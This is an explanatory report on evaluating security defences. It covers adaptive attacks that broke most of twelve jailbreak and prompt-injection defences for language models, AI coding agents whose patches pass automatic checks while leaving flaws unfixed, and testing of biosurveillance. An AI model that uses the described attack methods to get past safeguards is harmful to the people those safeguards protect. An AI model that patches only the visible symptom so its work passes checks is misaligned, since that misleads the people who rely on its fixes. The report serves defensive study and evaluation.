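Using new attacks and realistic background traffic makes a test fairer, but the test still measures only how well a defence stops attackers who have not studied it. A detector that catches nearly every attack in a large and varied collection may still miss all the attacks that an adaptive attacker designs to evade it.

### The average and the worst case

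A *static test set* is a fixed collection of attacks that testers chose without regard to the defence under test. It measures an average. Let *s*(*x*, *a*) be 1 when attack *a* gets harmful request *x* past a content screen, and 0 when it does not. Then

static miss rate = average of *s*(*x*, *a*) over the requests and attacks in the test set

worst-case miss rate = average over requests *x* of [the maximum of *s*(*x*, *a*) over all permitted attacks *a*]

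*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness with a maximum of this kind. The threat model specifies which attacks are permitted, and the maximum means that the attacker can pick the best one for each request.

Suppose testers try three attacks on 100 requests, and each attack gets a different ten requests through. The average success rate and the best single attack's success rate are both 10%, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each request gets 30 requests through. Carlini and colleagues therefore want testers to count a request as getting through if any attack succeeds on it. If a single answer would be a disaster, the attacker can choose the request as well, so the worst case is 1 if any request gets through and 0 if none does.

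A few hundred samples are often enough to estimate how well a defence performs on average. Measuring its worst-case performance would require checking every permitted attack, which is rarely possible. Testers instead search for strong attacks, but they may miss the strongest, so their results can underestimate how badly the defence can fail but never overestimate it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed. If a search finds no such attack, one may still exist.

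If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Someone trying to cause the failure has a better chance, so a serious but unsuccessful attack is stronger evidence that the system is reliable than a long run of random tests without a failure.

### What the attacker may know

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security engineers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, and Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. Testers should assume that the attacker knows the defence's whole design, because designs leak and outsiders can often infer them.

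The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, and so do random choices that a defence makes afresh for each input. The design of a content screen fails the first condition because a company can't rebuild the screen every time an employee reveals how it works.

### The record from image classifiers

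Research on *adversarial examples*, images changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them, showed how much an attacker's knowledge matters. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. One detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial images when the attacker didn't know it was there. When the attacker knew about it and took it into account, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger.

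Five of the ten detectors added no protection against attacks designed to evade them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner had included attackers who didn't know a detector was in use only to show that some detectors failed even against them. They later regretted not explaining this, and asked other researchers not to cite their paper as a reason for testing against such attackers.

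Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Many attack programs rely on the classifier's *gradient*, which measures how small changes to an image affect its answer. Seven of the nine defences hid or scrambled the gradient. This made the programs fail, but adversarial examples, images altered to fool the classifier, still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The better one still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack, which was consistent with its developers' claims.

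By 2020, nearly all developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found that every one did substantially worse than its developers had reported. Most gave no more protection than an ordinary classifier. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Developers had often taken an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence and reused it unchanged, which made it a static test of their own defence.

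Across the three studies, 30 of 32 defences failed at least partly. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a recorded attack that took only two and a half hours from the first look at the code, apparently a typical time.

Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate such work, because each defence needed its own attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave the task to AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench*. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones, and another broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The agents used models from early 2025, and today's are far more capable, so testers should assume that attackers have help from AI agents.

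### A checklist for testers

Carlini and colleagues wrote a long checklist based on the mistakes they had seen. Its main items also apply, with some changes, to defences other than image classifiers.

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| State what the attacker wants, knows and can do | Otherwise no experiment can contradict the claim |
| Attack the complete defence with attacks built for it | Existing attacks suit older defences |
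| Report performance on harmless inputs, and the full trade-off if the defence rejects some | A defence that rejects everything looks safe |
| Compare strong attackers with weak ones | If more knowledge or more steps make an attack worse, the attack is faulty |
| Relax the limits on the attacker | With no limits, the attack should always succeed |
| Double the length of the search | If success rises, the search had stopped too early |
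| Use attacks that really differ, including some absent from training | Near-copies add little, and the defence may have learned the familiar ones |
| Try new attacks on defences already known to be weak | An attack that fails there says nothing about a strong defence |
| Describe every attack, and release the code and trained model | Others can then look for mistakes |

Several of these items check whether the test itself works. Testers try the attack on a defence it should break, much as Mahoney and Chan checked their intrusion data with a detector that should have failed.

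Releasing the code also saves evaluators a lot of work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as evaluating them.

Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following them mechanically. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 failed at least one.

### Twelve defences for language models

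When researchers turned from images to language models, many went back to static test sets. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security tests of AI agents still use a fixed attack strategy, and that most leave out false alarms.

In October 2025, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations measured how misleading such tests can be. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's attacks on twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and some against *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI assistant will read. The team presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

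Three of the defences change the model's instructions, for instance by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Three train the model on known attacks. Four add a separate classifier as a filter, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. For each defence, the team chose whichever kind of attack seemed most likely to work, either an automated search that learned from the system's responses or attacks written by people, and verified the successes by hand.

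The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a given test. For most of the twelve defences, the originally reported rate was close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence that trained the model on known attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%, and another defence failed every time.

Seven of the defences can run on top of the same model. The table gives results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro working as an office assistant. The static attack is a standard template, and the adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per case.

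| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 77%* | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
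| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The starred figure comes from tests with another model, GPT-5 Mini. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the assistant completed 72% of its tasks under PromptGuard.

The static attack never succeeded against MELON or PIGuard, but it also never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, so it cannot show that either defence works. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. PIGuard resisted this search better than the other defences, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

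The results also support Kerckhoffs's principle. MELON relies on a hidden check, and on one open model, attackers using the search beat it 76% of the time without knowing about the check and 95% of the time when they knew the full design.

The success rate was not above 90% for every combination of model and defence. With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe more runs would raise those figures, but they did not test this. They also left out defences that fix the assistant's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because the design of those defences would have made the attacks fail in most of the test cases. Such defences suit only some tasks.

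In the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They typed their attempts into a web page and saw how the assistant responded, without knowing which defences might be in place. People beat all 40 challenges.

The contest and the automated search shared 29 cases. The contestants together succeeded in all of them, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because many people worked on each case while the search ran once. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

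Some defences did make individual attempts less likely to work. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. But if each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of at least one success, and real contestants learn from earlier attempts.

### Success after the first attempt

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures what an attacker gains by learning from earlier attempts. Its benchmark, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, has 21 scenarios in which one AI model tries to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts and can study the earlier responses, while the defender starts afresh each time. Three models played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

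| Defending model | Broken on the first attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract gives a slightly different range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 attempts. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so the search stopped too early by the standard of the 2019 checklist.

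These figures alone do not prove that the attackers learned anything. Each model faced 315 first attempts, and by the rule of three, no successes in 315 is still consistent with a success rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 13% of the time. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives stronger evidence. With the same number of tries, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who could not see them won none of 36.

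The overall rates also average over large differences between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate overall but lost 30 of 60 contests in a follow-up on one password scenario. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions, which cut the attackers' success rate across six scenarios from 41% to 26%. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios. In the password scenario, attackers won 18 of 45 contests both with and without it, so an attacker free to choose among scenarios would concentrate on passwords.

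Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, which worked in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against a different one. A fixed set of attacks that broke last year's model may therefore make a new model look much safer than it is.

Most combinations of models and scenarios had only five contests, and the defenders had no real tools to misuse. AI attackers may also refuse some strategies that people would use, so the true worst case could be higher than the one measured.

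### When two success rates are comparable

Whether a rate of 8% is better than one of 17% depends on how testers arrived at each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to (*measurement validity*).

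Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of coherence with a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, and the older one had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. They also gave an older model harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different grader.

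A developer could make a defence look better by allowing attackers fewer attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) avoids this within each category of attack by giving every technique the same number of queries.

Attack success rates can be misleading even when the attempts match. In one set of supposedly harmful requests, some were only for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests in its political category and judged that answering one would clearly break the AI company's rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers such requests has a high attack success rate without having done much wrong.

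The grader can distort a comparison as well. If *r* is the true success rate, *d* the share of true successes that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

measured success rate = *dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)

Suppose attackers succeed half the time against each of two systems. On the first, the grader counts 76% of successful attacks (*d*) and 16% of failed ones (*f*) as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, *d* is 90% and *f* is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy would not reveal why their measured rates differ. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's errors separately for each system and each type of attack.

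For a nearly perfect defence, *r* is close to zero and the measured rate is almost entirely *f*. FAR.AI's grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, so without further checks a flawless defence would have appeared to fail about 2.3% of the time. People need to read the apparent successes before drawing conclusions from such a low rate.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe the opposite error. A developer could build the test's own grader into the defence and block every answer it flags. The defence would then score perfectly, even if the grader missed harmful answers. They think such problems make language models harder to evaluate than image classifiers, for which researchers could at least agree on what counts as a mistake and how much an attacker may change an image.

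### Counting the attacker's effort

Allowing each attack the same number of queries is still a crude way to compare them, because one attack may need thousands of times as much computing per query as another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count the arithmetic operations an attacker uses. They plot the attack's success rate against this total and report how many operations it takes to reach 50%.

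One study compared three types of attack on ten models. Between the smallest and largest versions of one model, the computing needed for the most demanding attack rose twentyfold, from 20 trillion operations to 400 trillion. The computing needed for the least demanding attack rose only from 8 trillion operations to 23 trillion, and that attack still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten steps. A developer who tested only the most demanding attack would think the larger model was twenty times as hard to break, but an attacker would use the least demanding one.

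Safety training also had mixed effects. In one model it made two of the attacks more expensive, but the third reached a 50% success rate, which it had never done on the original model. The cost of the cheapest attack on the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between kinds of harmful request.

The relevant cost is therefore that of the cheapest permitted attack, just as the relevant success rate is that of the most successful one. The cheapest attack is equally hard to find, because there may always be a cheaper one that nobody has tried. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks designed for a particular defence, so a skilled attacker might spend less than their figures suggest. FAR.AI's cost figure for a universal jailbreak has the same limitation.

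### Whether the unlimited attacker is realistic

Ehghaghi and colleagues, like Gaynor, think defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. On this view, a defence may work well in practice even if it fails a test that gives the attacker full knowledge and ample computing power.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from intrusion detection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a collaboration between academics and industry that found no real attackers who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives some reasons. Outsiders cannot see the detector's internal workings or query it freely, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, which limits what an attacker can change.

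*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" attacks on machine learning and finds similar weaknesses in the case for concern. A real attacker would have gained nothing from some of them. Ordinary security measures could have largely prevented others, and academics staged some without malice.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to learn whether a defence works, and that how much computation it takes to break is a separate question. They accept that a defence can rely on needing more computation to break than attackers can obtain, as good encryption does. An attack that takes a cluster of ordinary graphics processors a day is within reach.

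The results are more persuasive than the argument. When the search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The contestants had only a text box, with no gradients or special access. The case against assuming unlimited attackers in tests is fairly strong for a detector hidden inside a company's network, but much weaker for a language model anyone can query.

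The cost of finding an attack also protects a defence less when attackers can share what they find. If a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and a thousand people use it, the cost is $14 per person.

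## Testing automated patching

An automated patching system works in five stages. It finds a possible flaw, builds an input that triggers it (a *proof of concept*), writes a fix, checks the fix and sends it out for people to install. A flaw stays open if any stage fails, so even if each stage handles 99% of flaws properly, about 5% remain open.

Testers need to check both whether an automated patching system finds every flaw that an attacker could exploit and whether each fix removes the cause of its flaw without breaking anything else. Most tests of fixes give the system a known flaw with a proof of concept, so even a perfect score on them is no evidence that the system can find unknown flaws.

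### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's competition tested every stage except deployment. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organisers and several competitors, analyse it in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 real open-source programs. Some required searching the whole program, others only a recent change to it.

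The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand, because well-known flaws and their fixes might have been in AI models' training data. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of concept up to two, with deductions for late or inaccurate submissions. Each patch had to stop every proof of concept that any team had found for that flaw. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the organisers also checked patches by hand after the competition, so a patch that only hid a crash was not enough.

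Together, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA reports that they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. No single system did as well as the combined 86% and 68%. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, failed without warning on every challenge from one program, which contained seven of the flaws.

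The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. Nobody can calculate a miss rate for these flaws because the total number is unknown.

The scores depended on reliability as much as on skill. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing without AI, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including some that the competitors had missed because their systems broke down. One program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space to build, which probably disabled two of the leading systems. Another program crashed only on its second run, so systems that ran their proof of concept only once discarded it. These are engineering problems, but attackers can still exploit the flaws that systems miss because of them.

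Some planted flaws were also unusually easy to repair. A few were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", a convention from hacking contests, and a system only had to delete them. A real attacker would not label a backdoor, so the label is an unintended clue of the kind that spoiled the 1999 intrusion-detection data.

AI models have become much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the models' success rate on the CyberGym benchmark rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But CyberGym is built from flaws that were already known. Estimates of residual risk can suggest how many unknown flaws remain, though these estimates only apply to searches similar to those already made.

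### Patches that pass and are still wrong

The usual automatic checks, which CodeMender runs, are that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the program's existing tests. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a patch *plausible* if it has passed validation but may not fix the flaw, because the validation may have covered only a few cases.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often plausible patches are wrong. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a model from early 2025 and gave it a proof of concept for each of the 63 planted flaws. For 53 of the flaws, it produced a patch that passed every automatic check. Two experts read these patches and judged 20 of them (38%) to be wrong. Atlantis, which used several patching agents and more checks, did better in the competition, but about 16% of its patches were wrong, as were 21% of the runner-up's.

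The experts found several kinds of mistake that the existing tests did not cover. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, agents often capped the number of repetitions without fixing what kept the loop going. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours along edges. Another removed a line that released memory, causing a memory leak.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a patch of this kind in detail. The flaw, which developers fixed long ago, was in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler turns each program into simpler instructions, which its virtual machine carries out. When a program passes values to a function, the compiler should hand over up to 14 separately but pack 15 or more into a single list. One condition in the compiler used the wrong number, so it sometimes handed over 15 separate values.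 The virtual machine then treated the first value as a list and read memory outside the proper bounds.

The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The AI agent left the compiler unchanged and added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but other parts of the virtual machine read values in the same way and could still crash. If the first value was a list, it passed the new check, and the program used its contents in place of all 15 values, producing a wrong answer without crashing.

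### PatchBench

Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland built PatchBench to catch such patches. They released it in September 2026 with 213 tasks from 32 open-source C or C++ projects. They chose only past flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent could not succeed just by editing the code where the program crashed.

They also wanted to prevent agents from repeating old fixes from memory. On SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark of 300 publicly known flaws, OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed 97.3% of tasks. Shen and colleagues compared three agents' patches with the original developers' patches and found that an average of 25% were extremely similar. When the same models received only the vulnerable code, with no tools to explore or test the program, the average was 11%.

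Shen and colleagues suspect that the tools give a model more context, which helps it recall the old fix. An agent with better tools may instead work out the right fix more often, and a simple flaw may have only one obvious fix, so the 25% could include some patches that the agents did not memorise. A benchmark of well-known flaws cannot separate recall from skill. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code so that the old patch would no longer fit. The share of apparently memorised patches fell to almost zero.

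Shen and colleagues then checked the patches at three levels. The weakest used only the original crashing input. The next added other crashing inputs that fuzzers had generated from the same flaw, typically several dozen per task. The strictest also checked normal behaviour by running harmless inputs through the patched program and comparing the results with those from a reference version that the team had repaired and checked by hand. The patched program also had to pass the project's own tests.

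| Agent and model | Passes with original input | Passes with several crashing inputs | Passes with normal behaviour checked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both of these models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
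| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

On average, the agents passed 83.1% of tasks when tested with only the original input and 45.3% when tested with every check, so the single-input test inflated their scores by a factor of 1.83. It also ranked them inaccurately. OpenHands, an open-source agent, running GPT-5 came fourth on that test but eighth on the full one.

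Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck took the top three places in the AI Cyber Challenge. Even with newer models, they did worse here than the best general-purpose coding agents. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to fixed procedures that helped weaker models but hinder stronger ones.

Nearly a third of the tasks, 67 in all, were not solved by any of the 11 agents. Raising the spending limit per task from $5 to $25 lifted Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, so money was not the main obstacle. Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a stricter check, and in 41 of them it had merely added a safeguard near the crash, as in the mruby example. Other patches changed the program's output or rejected valid inputs. In one network-analysis program, Buttercup stopped a crash by deleting the block of code that extracted certain details from encrypted connections.

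Comparing a patch's outputs with those of one reference version could be too strict, because two correct patches may behave differently. Shen and colleagues therefore read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison, and every one was wrong. They also found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left the cause partly unrepaired, which would lower Codex's true success rate to about 55%.

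These rates apply to flaws that are harder than average, and stronger models have come out since. But such flaws are not rare. For 92 of the 300 flaws in SEC-bench, the developers made their repair outside the functions in the crash report.

### Comparing the program before and after

PatchBench can compare a patch with a correct repair, but someone fixing a new flaw has no such repair. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, October 2026) proposed comparing the patched program with the original instead. A good patch should change the program's behaviour only on inputs that trigger the flaw.

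Their example comes from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The program reads a number from a file name and uses it to look up a place in a table, without checking that the table is long enough. The right fix rejects numbers that are too large. A wrong patch rejected every name the program could read, including all the valid ones. It compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, because none of them used a valid name. DeepDiff would run a valid name through both the original and patched versions. Only the original would create a file, so the patch would need a closer look.

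The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads both versions and suggests harmless inputs on which they might behave differently.
2. The system runs these inputs on the original program and discards any that crash it.
3. It runs the rest on both versions and records the values that the affected function writes to its variables.
4. It flags the patch if the two records differ, ignoring differences that mean nothing, such as memory addresses.

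Sarker and Lahiri tested this on 251 wrong patches and 134 correct ones. Running the harmless inputs and checking only for new crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the two versions caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct ones. When the system made the inputs by altering the original crashing input, without a language model, it caught only 10% of the wrong patches.

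DeepDiff's usefulness depends on how many patches are wrong. Suppose 160 of 1,000 patches are wrong, about the rate for Atlantis in the competition. DeepDiff would flag about 102 of those and 151 correct ones, so most of its warnings would be false. Of the 747 patches without a warning, 58 would still be wrong, or about 8%, compared with 16% of all patches. People would have to review the flagged patches, about one in four.

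Many of the false alarms arise because developers sometimes change normal behaviour on purpose while fixing a flaw. Requiring stronger evidence before raising a warning cut false alarms to 13%, but it also cut detection to 62%. In another version, the language model judged patches without running them and caught 79% of the wrong ones, with 19% false alarms. When Sarker and Lahiri required at least 12 separate findings from the model, false alarms fell to zero, but detection fell to 16%.

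DeepDiff misses a wrong patch if none of its inputs reveals a difference. It also cannot detect errors that were already in the original program. In the mruby case, the original and the agent's version silently gave the same wrong answers, so comparing them on those inputs would have shown no difference. The developers' correct patch would have changed the answers and might have triggered a warning. DeepDiff also does not test for other ways to trigger the original flaw.

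The 64% may be too high for AI-written patches. Sarker and Lahiri made their wrong patches by adding small errors to correct ones, as in mutation testing. Mahmud's tests on chip designs suggest that such errors are easier to catch than a language model's own mistakes. All the flaws were memory errors in C or C++ programs, and each was confined to a single function.

### Attacking the patched program

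A more direct way to find an incomplete fix is to attack it. *P2Patch*, by Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), does this with two AI agents. One exploits a known flaw and the other repairs it. The first then looks for another way to exploit the same flaw in the repaired program, and the next repair must also block any attack that succeeds.

In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent broke a patch that had already blocked the original attack. Some of these successful attacks may have been close variations on earlier ones, because the system checked only that each attack worked and that its command was not a repeat. In four runs, the agent was still succeeding when it reached the limit of four rounds.

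Iranmanesh and colleagues also wrote their own test attacks and hid them from both agents. The official fixes stopped 324 of these attacks. Averaged across the flaws, single-pass patches blocked 78.1% of those 324, and patches that had been through the contest blocked 84.7%. The average cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which seems cheap for the improvement. The main tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so stronger agents could change the results on both sides.

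Iranmanesh and colleagues also found that, for 40 of the 101 flaws, at least one attack still worked after the official fix. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the first repair. The flaws were not a random sample, so 40% is not a general failure rate for human patches. Deciding whether to trust AI patches still requires comparing them with human ones, but the AI Cyber Challenge's error rates of 16% to 38% come without a human figure measured in the same way.

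Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, are more pessimistic. They had two leading models patch six recent and complex flaws and found that few of the patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program. They conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to do harm than to fix a flaw. Six difficult flaws are too few to support such a broad claim, but the paper's advice that skilled engineers should review the patches fits the other results.

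### Found but not fixed

Human review is slow, and AI now finds flaws much faster than people can deal with them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and publishes a ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), published in November, reported a count of that ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the programs' maintainers, so about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix.

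The gap between findings and fixes is growing. The Next Web gave an early figure of 97 patched flaws. By 8 September, VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the newest count, 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, based on the ledger of 2 November. In about eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

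Most of the findings are candidates that no person has checked, so they do not show that maintainers have ignored more than 37,000 flaws. In October, Anthropic said that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and that this checking was the bottleneck. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The true total of fixes is therefore higher than 217, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

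Not every reported flaw needs a security fix. The ledger lists 1,654 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Anthropic puts the share of true positives at 94.2%, but VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The two figures may cover different sets of reports, and a report can describe a real bug that poses no security risk, but a volunteer has to read it either way.

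Users then have to install each fix. Critical updates to US hospital equipment take an average of 491 days, so a fix released on the day Project Glasswing began would reach a typical hospital device in August 2027.

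## Testing biosurveillance and DNA order screening

Testers can attack a patched program as often as they like, but they cannot release a dangerous pathogen in a city to see whether a surveillance system detects it. Biological attacks are so rare that a system may run for decades without facing one. New natural diseases are also rare. The National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) notes that emerging pathogens should not appear in US wastewater outside an outbreak, which makes it very uncertain how well monitoring would detect them. Testers can therefore measure false alarms using plenty of harmless samples, but they have almost no attacks from which to learn how often a system would miss one.

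People who test biosurveillance systems have to use substitutes for real threats, such as common diseases, killed microbes, harmless viruses and simulations. Companies that screen DNA orders for dangerous requests have a similar problem. Testers could create realistic attempts to get past the screening, but proving that the attempts were realistic would mean making the things the screening is supposed to stop.

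### BioWatch

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched BioWatch in 2003 to give early warning of an airborne biological attack. By 2015 the programme had about 600 air collectors in more than 30 areas and cost nearly $87 million a year. Staff removed the collectors' filters by hand, and laboratories tested them for the DNA of five threat agents. Results took 12 to 36 hours.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the system in *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015). From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch raised 149 alarms, none of them related to an attack or a threat to public health. If all 600 collectors had run every day for those 12 years, laboratories would have tested about 2.6 million filters, or about 18,000 for each alarm. That false-alarm rate is low, but every alarm was false because there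 were no attacks to detect.

DHS officials denied that the alarms were false positives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). They argued that the system had detected something in the environment, even if it was innocuous. Most of the alarms seem to have come from harmless relatives of one of the target bacteria. But the purpose of BioWatch was to detect attacks, and these alarms burdened officials. One in Washington in 2005 led officials to consider closing the National Mall. Health authorities decided to disregard that alarm and others, sometimes after hours of tense discussion.

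Nobody knew how many attacks BioWatch would miss. DHS said it could detect any attack large enough to make 10,000 people ill. To support that claim, DHS needed to work out how sensitive each detector had to be, then show that the detectors were that sensitive. In 12 years it had not set any such requirement. It had commissioned four main tests, all with substitutes for a real attack:

| Part tested | Substitute | Main limitation |
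|---|---|---|
| Whole detector | Killed versions of four of the five agents | A test chamber is unlike a city, and killed agents may behave differently from live ones |
| Filter washing and DNA extraction | Killed versions of four of the five agents | Hard to extend to the whole detector |
| Air collector | A harmless bacterium and artificial particles | Represented only one of the five agents |
| DNA tests | Purified or copied DNA | May not include everything found outdoors |

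BioWatch also detected a harmless organism that testers released outdoors. But the testers did not vary the amount systematically, so the result could not show the smallest release the system would detect.

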